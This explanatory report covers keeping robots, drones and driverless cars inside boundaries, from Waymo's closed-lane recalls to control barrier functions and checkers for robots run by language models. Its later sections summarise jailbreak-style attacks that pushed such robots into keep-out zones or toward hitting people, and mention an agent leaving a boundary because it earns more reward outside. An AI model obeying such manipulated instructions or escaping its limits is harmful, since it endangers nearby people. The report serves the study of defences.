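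Software usually calculates the uncertainty in a robot's position from assumptions about its sensors, and those assumptions can be wrong. If a metal shed reflects signals in a way they exclude, the stated error may remain 0.5 m while the true error is 5 m. The operator can detect this by testing the robot at surveyed points, including some right beside the shed.

### Boundaries that appear in the world

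A driverless car can locate itself to within 10 cm and still drive into a closed lane if its map doesn't show the closure. Road crews' cones, closed ramps, police stops and street markets all make maps out of date. Some of these changes reach a map in time, but others last twenty minutes and nobody records them.

The car has to use cameras, laser scanners and trained networks to recognise a boundary marked by cones. Unlike a geofence, a check on cones therefore depends on the sort of learned perception whose errors it is supposed to guard against. A no-entry zone around a person has the same weakness. If the perception system classifies a coned lane as open, an enforcement layer that uses its output will let the car in.

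The operator chooses how far from a mapped boundary a machine must begin to stop, but if the car has to recognise the boundary itself, that margin is the distance at which it does so. With a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 85 m to stop from 29 m/s (65 mph), but only 16 m from 11 m/s (25 mph). A car that recognises a closure at 50 m can therefore stop easily on a city street, but on a freeway it has recognised the closure far too late to stop before it.

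### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

The best-documented failures of this kind involve Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Waymo began offering public freeway rides in November 2025, after years of freeway driving in California (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

Waymo described the first incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. On April 11, 2026, a car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and five more such entries followed on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put mitigations in place. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. On June 8, it decided to recall all 3,871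 of its fifth-generation systems that could drive on freeways without a human driver.

The filing gives two possible causes, which may have acted together: the system failed to recognise the construction zone, or it was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, recalled in The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. That would fit the second cause, though one passenger's impression is weak evidence.

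The two causes need different remedies. A separate rule barring the car from any lane it has recognised as closed would fix bad priorities, but not a failure to recognise the closure. The rule would also need exceptions, because if a lorry swerves into the car's path, an empty coned lane may be the safest place to go. So the system has to weigh the closure against other dangers, and it can get the weighting wrong.

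Waymo addressed both causes in its software update, according to the version of the report that NHTSA received on July 2. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote staff help a car that had entered one. It began resuming freeway driving on June 25.

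The entries began again in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. The last three especially weaken the case for the fix. As Wilkins (2026) points out in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, Waymo had updated its software on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three days later the cars drove into lanes marked off with cones.

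California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) based its response on two incidents. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the first to November 5, when three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The date of the first incident is somewhat uncertain, because KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, published on November 17, places it "last week", which fits November 9 better. The three cars near Burlingame may therefore be the three that entered coned lanes after the update.

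On November 11 the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The order applies to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The department called the cars' freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that before the cars can return, Waymo must show that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo also paused driverless freeway service in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority, but continued testing on freeways with a specialist in the car.

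On November 19 Waymo filed a second recall over closed freeway lanes. It covers 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems, apparently the whole fleet. On November 30 Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime. This interim measure relies on the cars' maps, which show which roads are freeways, rather than on the cars' ability to recognise closed lanes. The cars had already failed to do that, and they may not reliably detect every coned lane.

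### Markets, police officers and floods

City streets have temporary boundaries too. On September 20, 2026, a Waymo car entered the South Pearl Street Farmers Market in Denver twenty minutes before it opened, according to TechSpot's *A driverless Waymo car wandered into a farmers market*. The organisers had put up barricades and signs but moved the barricades aside to let vendors' vehicles in, and the Waymo followed those vehicles. Waymo said the car was already heading for an address on the street when setup began, and that it recognised the situation and manoeuvred out. Nobody was hurt, and the market's manager said the car had not driven recklessly.

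A human driver could have made the same mistake, because the gap in the barricades was open, though the organisers meant it only for vendors. A steward could have explained this to a human driver through the window, but the workers in Denver had no obvious way to tell the car.

Recognising a boundary once may not be enough. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo's other November recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. An order to stop still applies when a van passes in front of the officer, so the software has to store the order and determine what would cancel it. Waymo completed that update on November 6. NHTSA has also opened an inquiry into whether an earlier update failed. That update was supposed to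 make Waymo's cars wait for school buses whose red lights are flashing, but by Waymo's own account of when it deployed the update, most of the violations came later.

Water on a road also creates a boundary. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) describes how a Waymo drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio in April. The interim remedy, according to *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026), was to tighten the service's weather limits and update the maps. As with the freeways, Waymo fell back on limits that don't require a car to judge the hazard when it gets there. The drawback is lost service on wet days when the roads are passable.

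### What the crash record can settle

Waymo told ABC News that the incidents cited by the DMV caused no injuries or collisions, and Potter quotes the company calling them "largely isolated". The company claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes with injuries. Independent data support a smaller advantage. TechSpot reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety counted 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans, a 68% lower rate over roughly 50 million miles. It also cautions that operating conditions and the comparison with average drivers favor Waymo.

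A good crash record doesn't prove good containment. Construction zones make up a small part of all driving, so a car could handle them badly and still have few crashes per million miles. None of the autumn's eleven entries involved a collision, but this is weak evidence that such entries are safe. If each entry had an independent 20% chance of a collision, there would still be about a 9% chance of no collisions in eleven entries. The June report also doesn't count the closures the cars handled correctly, so it gives no failure rate.

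The entries described in the two freeway recalls are hard to call "isolated", since 15 of the 24 happened on three days. Human drivers mostly make mistakes one at a time, but cars that run the same software are likely to misread the same arrangement of cones in the same way. If one car enters a closure by mistake, every car that reaches it can do the same until somebody intervenes. A fleet operator therefore needs a way to restrict the map for all the other cars within minutes of the first entry. Remote staff could do this even before the recognition problem is solved.

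### Making a boundary easier to detect

Planned closures, like those in Phoenix, are the easiest to add to a map because the road authority knows about them in advance and can publish their coordinates and times. Crews start early, finish late and shift their cones, so the published closure needs a margin in both space and time. This method doesn't work for police traffic breaks, because the boundary moves down the road with the patrol cars.

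Another approach is to make the physical boundary readable by a simple sensor. Some robot vacuum cleaners stop at a magnetic strip on the floor, so they don't need to recognise a doorway. Road crews could use cones that broadcast their positions, which an enforcement layer could read without relying on the driving model's cameras. Such cones would bring back the problems of satellite positioning, because a cone can broadcast the wrong position, its battery can run out, and an attacker can imitate its signal. The vehicle also couldn't treat a missing signal as a reason to stop, as the lawnmower does, because almost every open road would have no cones broadcasting.

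## Enforcing the boundary from outside the agent

A yard robot can locate the boundary exactly and still drive across it, so something separate from the agent has to stop it. The options range from a wall, which needs no sensors, to software that edits the agent's commands many times a second. More flexible methods let robots do more useful work near the boundary and people, but they depend on more parts working.

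### Walls, tethers and mechanical stops

A wall can contain a robot whatever policy it runs, but only up to a certain force. A 200 kg yard robot driving at 3 m/s has 900 J of kinetic energy. A fence panel that stops the robot while bending 5 cm has to exert an average force of 18,000 N, about the weight of a large car. A software update that doubled the robots' top speed would quadruple that load. The operator has to check the fence again whenever the robots become heavier, faster or stronger.

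A tether can restrain a machine in the open. The UK CAA accepts one as a way to show that a drone can't leave its operational volume, even at high robustness. A tether needs no position estimate, only a sound line, anchor and attachment point. But it confines the machine to a circle, or a dome in the air, which rarely fits the site. A robot on a 30 m tether anchored in the middle of the yard could reach only 47% of it, and several tethered robots would soon get tangled.

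For a robot arm, the equivalent is a steel block that stops a joint from turning past a set angle. The block is cheap and hard to defeat, but someone has to move it with a spanner whenever the task changes.

Fenced robots can still be useful. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) reports that Agility's humanoid had moved more than 300,000 orders for the logistics company GXO while it could work only inside defined zones. The fence limited it to jobs that fit in a work cell, such as moving items from a line to another spot in the same zone.

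### Interlocks and safety-rated monitoring

A fence with a gate needs an interlock, a switch that stops the machine when somebody opens the gate. Designers usually wire it so that current flows only while the gate is closed, so a cut wire also stops the machine. The machine has to stop before the person reaches it. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 m in half a second, so a machine that takes half a second to stop must be at least that far from the gate. Alternatively, a lock can hold the gate shut until the machine has stopped.

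Interlocks mostly protect people entering the yard, but robots can also leave through the gate, including any that have learned to wait beside it. An interlock prevents this if it keeps the gate locked until every robot has stopped, then cuts drive power while the gate is open. The robots are therefore idle for the 1% of the time that the gate is open, plus the time they take to stop and restart. The staff are usually the weak point, because they may tape a magnet over the switch if the stops annoy them.

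Safety-rated monitoring does a similar job without a fence. A laser scanner can monitor a zone of floor and stop the robot when anything enters it, and a controller can read an arm's joint angles and stop the arm when it passes a limit. Both need a margin, as a geofence does, because the robot takes time to stop. Suppose an arm turns at 90° a second, takes 0.1 s to react and then brakes evenly for 0.2 s. It turns a further 18° after passing the limit, which moves a tool at the end of a 2 m reach by 63 cm.

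"Safety-rated" means that the designers have shown the function rarely fails in a dangerous way. According to Automation World, Digit has a safety controller that meets performance level d. Under machinery standards, that level allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Operating experience can't confirm such a low rate. Claims Journal reports that Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours. Even with no dangerous failures, that record would only rule out rates above about one in 22,000 hours. The rating therefore has to come from analysing the parts and the software.

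A rating also covers only the function engineers specified. They can rate "stop when the scanner detects an object within 2 m" because they can work out how the scanner might fail. Rating "stop when the network recognises a person" is much harder. Digit 5 has a software-based safety control but still relies partly on AI to detect people.

### Ending a drone's flight

A drone is harder to fence in, so operators often fit a separate device that ends the flight. The CAA lists four ways to show that no single failure will carry a drone past its ground risk buffer. It accepts a tether, an independent flight termination system, an independent second flight control system that brings the drone down in a controlled way, and a fail-safe monitor that triggers when something critical, such as navigation, fails.

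EASA's *MOC Light-UAS-2511-01 Comment Response Document*, written under the previous version of SORA, shows the reasoning behind a simple design. EASA wanted a plug-in device that operators could declare without a full design review. It required the device to be segregated from the flight control system and assumed that it would fail at a rate of 10⁻² per flight hour. That is a modest standard, but the device matters only after something else has failed. Safran, an aerospace company that commented on the draft, gave the baseline rate for losing control at SAIL II as 10⁻² per flight hour. If the two failures are independent and a flight lasts an hour, both will happen on about one flight in 10,000. EASA puts the chance of leaving the buffer even lower, below 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, presumably because many drones that lose control crash before leaving it.

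The device's independence from the drone matters far more than the quality of either. If the device takes its position from the drone's own satellite receiver, one false signal defeats both. The CAA warns that outside events such as hail, lightning, bird strikes and strong radio fields can also disable two systems that look separate on a diagram.

The trigger determines which departures the device can stop. Azur Drones, another company that commented on EASA's draft, gave two examples. In the first, the pilot enters a combination on the control sticks, and the radio link carries a command that brakes the rotors, so this fails if the link is down. In the second, a sensor on the drone cuts power to the motors after the drone has tilted too far for a set time. This would stop a tumbling drone, but a drone flying level and steady towards the town would never trigger it. EASA instructed that emergency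 procedures should trigger termination when the drone reaches the outer edge of the operational volume. A trigger based on position works whatever the reason for leaving, so it also covers an agent that leaves because it earns more reward outside.

The main drawback is false alarms. If the device triggers wrongly once in 10,000 flight hours, a fleet that flies 100,000 hours a year will have about ten working drones fall out of the sky each year.

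### Filtering commands with a control barrier function

Each of these devices intervenes abruptly when a limit is reached. A software filter can instead correct the agent's commands gradually as the robot approaches the boundary. The most common mathematical tool for this is the control barrier function.

The designer first chooses a function h(x) of the robot's state x that is zero or more inside the permitted region and negative outside. For the yard, h can simply be the distance to the nearest edge. The filter then permits only commands for which

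dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h is large, so the robot may approach quickly. At the edge, h is zero, so the distance may no longer shrink at all. A robot that always approaches as fast as the rule allows follows h(t) = h(0)·e^(−αt), which gets ever closer to zero without reaching it.

If the agent's command satisfies the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the filter picks the permitted command u closest to the agent's command, usually by minimising |u − u_agent|².

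In the yard, with α = 0.5 per second, a robot 4 m from the edge may approach it at no more than 2 m/s, and a robot 1 m away at no more than 0.5 m/s. The filter limits only the part of the velocity that points at the edge. If a robot 1 m away is commanded to move at 2 m/s along the edge and 1.5 m/s towards it, the filter leaves the speed along the edge unchanged and cuts the speed towards it to 0.5 m/s, so the robot can keep clearing debris along the fence. To allow for position error, the operator can define h as the estimated distance minus 0.5 m, which lowers the caps at 4 m and 1 m to 1.75 m/s and 0.25 m/s.

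So far this assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. It actually brakes at a = 1.5 m/s², so to stop within a distance d it may drive no faster than √(2ad).

| Distance to edge | Cap with α = 0.5 | Braking bound √(2ad) | Cap with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 3.0 m/s | 4.2 m/s | 12.0 m/s |
| 4 m | 2.0 m/s | 3.5 m/s | 8.0 m/s |
| 2 m | 1.0 m/s | 2.4 m/s | 4.0 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.5 m/s | 1.7 m/s | 2.0 m/s |

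The cap stays below the braking bound at every distance that matters in the yard when α = 0.5, but not when α = 2. With α = 2, the filter would let a robot drive at its top speed of 3 m/s until it was 1.5 m from the edge. Stopping from that speed takes 3 m, so the robot would end up 1.5 m outside even if it reacted instantly. The rule would hold in theory, but the robot couldn't carry out any command that satisfied it.

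As the robot slows along the cap v = αd, it must decelerate at αv. If its brakes provide at most 1.5 m/s², the largest α it can follow from 3 m/s is 0.5. If α is between 0.5 and 1, the robot will briefly exceed the cap but can still stop inside the boundary. If α is above 1, it may cross the edge. A safer design enforces the lower of this cap and the braking bound, with the reaction time included in the braking bound.

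A gentle cap makes the robot take longer to approach the edge. With α = 0.5, it needs 3.6 seconds to go from 6 m away to 1 m away. A robot that braked at the last possible moment would cover the same 5 m in about 1.8 seconds, but it would be moving faster at the 1 m point.

### A geofence filter for cars

A car is harder to filter than a yard robot because its steering and force commands affect its position only after a delay. *PCARNN–DCBF* (Yu and Scheidegger, 2025) presents a filter that keeps a car inside a polygon, with h as the distance to the polygon's edge. The filter handles the delay by looking 0.3 s ahead.

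In each control cycle, the filter predicts where the car will be after 0.3 s if it follows the original command. It passes the command on if the predicted distance to the edge is at least (1 − γ) times the current distance, and no less than a fixed target. The constant γ plays the role of α. If the prediction falls short, the filter estimates how much a change in steering or braking would help, and solves a small optimisation problem to find the command closest to the original that meets the condition. If it finds no solution, it brakes as hard as it can.

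All this relies on a good prediction. Yu and Scheidegger start with a standard physics model that treats the car as a bicycle, with one wheel per axle. It becomes inaccurate in hard cornering because it leaves out effects such as weight shifting between the wheels. They therefore add neural networks that learn corrections from driving data. One set of corrections covers how the car moves by itself, and the other covers how strongly it responds to commands:

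rate of change of state = (f + Δf) + (g + Δg)·u

Here f and g come from the physics model, Δf and Δg are the networks' corrections, and u is the command. Because u appears only multiplied by terms that don't depend on it, the filter's problem stays simple enough to solve in real time. Setting Δf and Δg to zero leaves the physics model. But the filter doesn't estimate how wrong the corrected model may be at a given moment, so it keeps the same margin on ice as on a dry road.

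Yu and Scheidegger tested the filter in the driving simulator CARLA with an electric Audi and a petrol Lincoln. Their main measure, CF1, multiplies the filter's accuracy in deciding when to intervene (the F1 score) by the share of its correct interventions that keep the car inside the boundary. The best versions scored 0.935 on the Audi and 0.922 on the Lincoln. The better of two physics-only models scored 0.896 and 0.905, so the learned corrections helped a little. The best versions intervened unnecessarily in 6.6% of safe cases on the Audi and 5.0% on the Lincoln.

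Escapes and false alarms both lower the score, so 0.935 doesn't mean that the filter contained the car 93.5% of the time. A filter that lets nothing out could get this score, but so could one that fails in about 12% of the dangerous cases. That difference is most of what matters to someone who has to approve a boundary.

The short preview can also leave the car too little room to stop. With γ = 0.45, the setting that worked best on the Audi, the filter lets a car 10 m from the edge cover 4.5 m of that in 0.3 s, which is 15 m/s. If the car brakes at 6 m/s², it needs almost 19 m to stop from that speed, so it can stay inside only by steering. The test results fit this. When Yu and Scheidegger let the same Audi model use only its brakes, the filter's score fell to 0.603. A cruder rule, which simulated a full emergency stop up to 5 s ahead and intervened if the car would end up outside, scored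 0.794. A filter that looks only a fraction of a second ahead should probably also run that check, especially where there is no room to swerve.

A higher γ lets the car get closer to the edge. On the Audi, raising it from 0.40 to 0.60 cut the median closest approach from 70 cm to 12 cm and the score from 0.911 to 0.803. In their discussion, Yu and Scheidegger describe low values as more permissive, but their formula and results show the opposite.

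The emergency brake may also be a weaker safeguard than it looks. Yu and Scheidegger keep the optimisation solvable by letting the filter break the distance condition at a heavy penalty. Because this softened problem always has a mathematical solution, the brake would seem to act only if the solver itself failed. The filter already logs how far it breaks the condition, and a designer could use that number to trigger the brake.

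Yu and Scheidegger acknowledge that they have no formal proof that the filter can always find a safe command. They tested only fixed regions, without moving obstacles or position errors, and they plan to try the system on a real vehicle in slippery winter conditions. Whatever those tests show, their advice on architecture seems sound. They recommend that a single onboard safety controller have sole control of the brakes and steering, and that outside services only be able to send it requests.

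### Shielding

Some agents choose from a list of actions, such as "speed up", "hold" and "slow down", instead of sending continuous commands. Researchers constrain these agents with shielding, which either removes forbidden actions from the list before the agent chooses or replaces a forbidden choice afterwards. The designer computes in advance which actions to forbid.

Suppose the yard is divided into 1 m cells, and a robot moves 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step and can change its speed by at most one each step. The computation starts by marking every state outside the yard as bad. It then marks any state in which every available action leads to a bad state, and repeats this until it finds no more. A robot with one free cell ahead and a speed of 3 is still in the yard, but it must move at least two cells, so its state is bad too. The shield then forbids any action that leads to a bad state. A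 robot with four free cells ahead and a speed of 2 may hold its speed or slow down, but it may not speed up, because that would leave it at speed 3 with one free cell.

A shield rules out actions that look harmless now but make a boundary crossing unavoidable later, which a filter with a short preview can miss. The shield's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model. If the model assumes that the robot can lose one unit of speed per step, but the robot needs two steps on wet ground, some of the permitted actions are no longer safe.

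The other problem with shields is the number of possible states. With 6,000 cells, four speeds and eight headings, one robot has 192,000, which a laptop can handle. Two robots that must also avoid each other have about 37 billion. Designers usually reduce the number by using larger cells or shielding each robot separately, but both make the shield block more safe actions than necessary. Shields also work poorly with models that output joint movements, because those movements aren't chosen from a short list. For robots run by language models, a rule checker can do a similar job on written plans.

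### When stopping is dangerous

Nearly all these methods end by stopping the machine, which is usually right for a wheeled robot on level ground. But an arm that stops while pressing someone against a wall keeps them pinned, so rescuers need a way to release it.

Cutting the power to a 5 kg drone at 60 m makes it fall. Without air resistance, it would hit the ground at 34 m/s with about 2,900 J of energy, more than three times that of the 200 kg yard robot at full speed. Cutting the power is acceptable only if nobody is underneath, which the operator has to ensure before take-off with the ground risk buffer. Over a crowd, a controlled landing a little further away would be much better, if the system that performs it still works.

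Unlike a parked car, a humanoid can fall over after it stops. ISO defines robots with "actively controlled stability" as those that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. If a robot with its centre of mass 1 m above the ground is leaning by 1° when its joints lock, it will be leaning by 30° about 1.3 seconds later. A robot 1.7 m tall that stops half a metre inside the boundary could fall with its head more than a metre outside, so the margin has to include the robot's height.

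Automation World calls Digit's controlled stop, which keeps the power on until the robot has slowed down, a Category 1 stop. A Category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. Slowing down under control and sitting down, as Digit 5 can, both need energy and a working controller. A robot with a 90-minute battery therefore has to keep some charge in reserve for its last stop.

A study group at the engineering body IEEE considers falling the main safety problem of humanoids, according to MIT Technology Review. The group's proposals include measurable definitions of stability, test methods and standards for how a robot should respond when it falls, according to The Robot Report.

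A driverless car that stops in its lane on a freeway risks being hit from behind. A driver travelling at 29 m/s who takes 1.5 s to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 114 m to stop. If the driverless car has stopped just beyond a bend with 100 m of visibility, that driver will hit it unless there is room to swerve. The hard braking that Yu and Scheidegger use as a last resort makes sense on a test track but could kill someone on a freeway. They distinguish it from a full "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which a car brings itself to a safer stopped condition. On a freeway, that often means driving on to the shoulder or to the next exit, which may take the car further outside its operating conditions for a minute or so.

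The plan therefore has to include a safe stop before the machine needs one. A car should join a freeway only if it will probably be able to reach a stopping place from every stretch of its route, just as a shield keeps a robot out of states with no good action left.

### The standards for industrial and balancing robots

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself and Part 2 covers the application and the cell around it. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists the main changes to Part 1, which now sorts robots into two classes for the reliability of their safety functions, sets a test for the maximum force of Class I robots, and adds requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety. Part 1 also now includes the rules for robots that share a workspace with people, which used to be a separate document. According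 to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, Part 1 requires more than 20 safety functions, while the 2011 version required only a few.

The revision leaves out much of what is new about AI-controlled robots. ISO (2025) excludes from Part 2 uses in areas open to the public, healthcare, military and household uses, and the lifting of people. It also excludes the hazards of mobility when an arm is mounted on a moving platform, so if the yard robots had arms, the standard would help with the arms but not with the driving.

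The draft standard for robots that must balance, ISO 25785-1, was still in committee in June 2026. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), published by Novanta, a supplier in the working group, says that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to publication in mid-2028. Automation World reported in 2025 that development could take up to four years. The draft still needs comments and a vote across ISO, then final approval. A second part will cover how companies install such robots in a workplace.

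Novanta describes the group's approach as defining safety outcomes and letting manufacturers decide how to achieve them. That leaves room for new designs, but it makes compliance harder to check than with a rule about fence heights. Agility, which proposed the standard, already has about $300 million in multiyear orders for Digit and unveiled Digit 5 nearly two years before the standard's earliest likely publication date. Until the standard is published, buyers will have to rely mostly on Agility's own evidence to judge whether Digit 5 stops safely beside a person.

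## Limits stated in words for robots run by language models

The enforcement methods described so far work with numbers, such as a distance to the edge, a joint angle or a speed. People who share a home with a robot may also want limits that are easier to put into words. A parent may want the robot to stay out of the nursery and to carry nothing hot past the kitchen counter. Coordinates can express the nursery limit once somebody has mapped the room, but not the kitchen limit, because whether the robot may pass the counter depends on whether it is carrying something hot.

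Such limits are easier to enforce when the language model writes its plan in a readable form. In many research systems, the model answers a request with a list of function calls, such as goto(kitchen) or inspect(stove), and a separate program can check these calls before ordinary navigation software carries them out.

### What words add to coordinates

A limit stated in words can depend on objects, people and purpose. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of picking up a chainsaw to cut through a table leg, which is fine for a robot demolishing a wooden structure but not for a robot butler clearing the dining table. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) sorts the operating limits of robots into eight types. Geofencing the workspace is one, and others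 include payload, temperature and the objects a robot may handle.

Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues argue in *Beyond alignment* (Science Robotics, 2026) that this dependence on context keeps the safety training developed for chatbots from carrying over to robots. A chatbot can refuse to explain how to build a bomb whatever the circumstances, but a robot gets requests that are harmless in some settings and dangerous in others. The paper's senior author, George Pappas, points out in Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) that pouring hot water into a mug is fine, while pouring it onto someone's hand is not. Researchers have also induced robots run by language models to ignore their instructions. Robey and colleagues want to combine three defences: explicit written rules for the model, checks at several stages between the request and the motors, and training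 data that covers physical safety.

Agents tested in simulated homes have rarely refused hazardous instructions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews one benchmark with 450 hazardous household tasks, in which agents refused only 5% to 10% of the hazardous instructions. In another benchmark, even models that were good at perceiving hazards almost never refused.

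Models appear able to identify what is likely to hurt people from a written description, but to have trouble applying this to what the camera shows and what the robot is about to do. Jindal and colleagues gave models 319 written scenarios based on hospital injury reports and asked which injury was most likely. The three best models of September 2025 averaged 92.3% accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy was 40% lower when it had to recognise risks in video. If so, ignorance of danger is probably not the main cause of the gap that Robey and colleagues describe, and better perception could close part of it.

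### Putting the limit in the prompt

The simplest way to impose a limit in words is to add it to the model's instructions. In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) tried this with GPT-4 and a physical Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. They gave the robot two fetching tasks and up to ten limits, such as "never put book in mailbox". It kept to all its limits in only 34% of runs, and in none of the runs with more than five limits.

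Models newer than GPT-4 also struggled when a limit required them to judge what they saw. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests how well models understand physical safety. In one part of its second version, Jindal and colleagues showed models 164 generated images, each with a stated limit. For example, a model might be told that a robot can lift at most 20 kg and asked to point to the objects the robot can safely pick up. An answer counted as a violation if any point landed on a forbidden object. The models of September 2025 violated the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. No robot took part, so these figures measure judgement and not physical behaviour.

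Training helped. After Jindal and colleagues fine-tuned one of Google's robot models on 200 more examples, it had a lower violation rate than any of the other models. In July 2026 Google reported "significant gains" in how well its newest reasoning model follows safety instructions. But compliance still depends on the model itself, so an operator who wants an enforcement layer needs a separate checker.

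### From a sentence to a formula

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe such a checker, called RoboGuard. Suppose the limit is "stay out of the nursery" and somebody asks the robot to see whether the baby's window is open. The check would then run as follows:

1. The robot's mapping software builds a graph of the home. Some nodes are regions where the robot can drive, and others are objects, each linked to the region from which the robot can reach it. The nursery might appear as region_4, with a cot and a window attached.
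2. A language model inside the checker receives the written limits, the list of functions the robot can call, and the graph. It doesn't see the user's request, so a manipulative request can't influence it directly. It has to work out that region_4 is the nursery, perhaps only from the cot.
3. The model writes a rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for what must hold over a sequence of steps: G(!goto(region_4)). G means "always" and ! means "not", so the rule reads "at every step, the robot does not go to region_4".
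4. Conventional software turns the rule into a small state machine and runs the plan through it, one call at a time. The call goto(hall) is allowed, but goto(region_4) breaks the rule.
5. The checker rejects the plan. Ravichandran and colleagues say that RoboGuard follows the user's plan as far as safety allows, but the algorithm they print either accepts the whole plan or falls back on the safety rule alone. Here the robot could satisfy that rule by staying where it is.

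Yang and colleagues' earlier Safety Chip checks each action as the planner proposes it and tries to repair the plan. In one of their examples, the robot has to reach the toilet, but it must enter the bedroom before the living room and the living room before the bathroom. The planner first proposes the bathroom. The checker blocks this, and a language model explains which limit the move would break. The planner then proposes the living room, which the checker also blocks. On the third attempt, the planner starts with the bedroom and visits the rooms in order. When the limits contradicted the task itself, the Safety Chip stopped the robot, while robots with limits only in their prompts tried to finish the task and broke the limits.

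A rule about hot objects needs a condition. It could look like this:

G((is_grabbed(pan) & is_hot(pan)) → !agent_at(dining_room))

The limit reads "at all times, if the robot is holding the pan and the pan is hot, the robot is not in the dining room". The Safety Chip can track whether the robot has grabbed something and where it is, but it has no term for temperature. Someone would have to add one, along with a sensor or model to determine when it is true.

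### What the formula leaves out

It is easy to make small mistakes when translating a sentence into logic. Yang and colleagues turn "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge" into !is_grabbed(pie) U is_in(salmon, freezer), where U means "until". The formula replaces fish with salmon and the fridge with a freezer, presumably because those are the closest names in the system's vocabulary. In standard temporal logic, "until" also requires the salmon to reach the freezer eventually, whereas the English sentence lets the robot leave both foods alone. Several of the paper's other formulas use a weaker operator without this requirement. To catch such mistakes, Yang and colleagues had experts check every formula, which is easier than writing one from scratch.

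The nursery rule, G(!goto(region_4)), also has a gap. It stops the robot from choosing the nursery as a destination, but not from driving through it to reach a bathroom on the other side. In the planner that Ravichandran and colleagues used, goto takes the most efficient route, whichever rooms that crosses. The planner's inspect function also drives the robot to whatever it inspects, so inspect(window_2) could take it into the nursery without any call to goto. The checking model can write extra rules for inspect, but a checker that reads only function calls can't check the route.

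A geofence around the nursery would cover both cases, because it checks where the robot is rather than which function took it there. For a fixed room, the operator should use the geofence and keep the written rule for conditions that coordinates can't express, such as "unless the baby is out". Ravichandran and colleagues also warn that temporal logic may not suit cases where safety depends on the robot's dynamics. A limit such as "slow down near children" needs a speed filter, such as a control barrier function, underneath the check on the plan.

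### How well the checkers worked

Both groups tested their checkers in simulation and on a real robot:

| Checker | Setting | Robot used for comparison | Unsafe without the checker | Unsafe with the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Chip (Yang and colleagues) | Simulated homes | Limits in the prompt | 44% | 0% with expert-checked formulas, 6% to 16% without |
| Safety Chip | Real Spot robot | Limits in the prompt | 66% | 0% |
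| RoboGuard (Ravichandran and colleagues) | Simulated maps | No checker, under attack | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboGuard | Real Jackal robot | No checker, under attack | 100% | 0% |

For the Safety Chip, "unsafe" means that a run broke one of the limits. The unsafe rates of zero depend on experts having checked the formulas. On the real Spot, Yang and colleagues also assumed that there were no translation errors or mechanical failures, so that result shows that the checker enforces a correct formula, as designed. The unsafe rates of 6% to 16% better indicate what happens when nobody checks the translation. Mistranslated limits also stopped robots from finishing their work. In the simpler set of simulated tasks, the success rate was 98% with expert-checked formulas and 76% without.

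Ravichandran and colleagues gave RoboGuard three general rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. Attackers tried to make the robot do seven harmful things, such as entering a keep-out zone or hitting a person. The tests ran in simulation on maps that the real robot had built, with regions and objects added or removed at random. When attackers could see RoboGuard's internal state, the failure rate rose to 5.2%. RoboGuard let the robot carry out all the harmless tasks in these tests.

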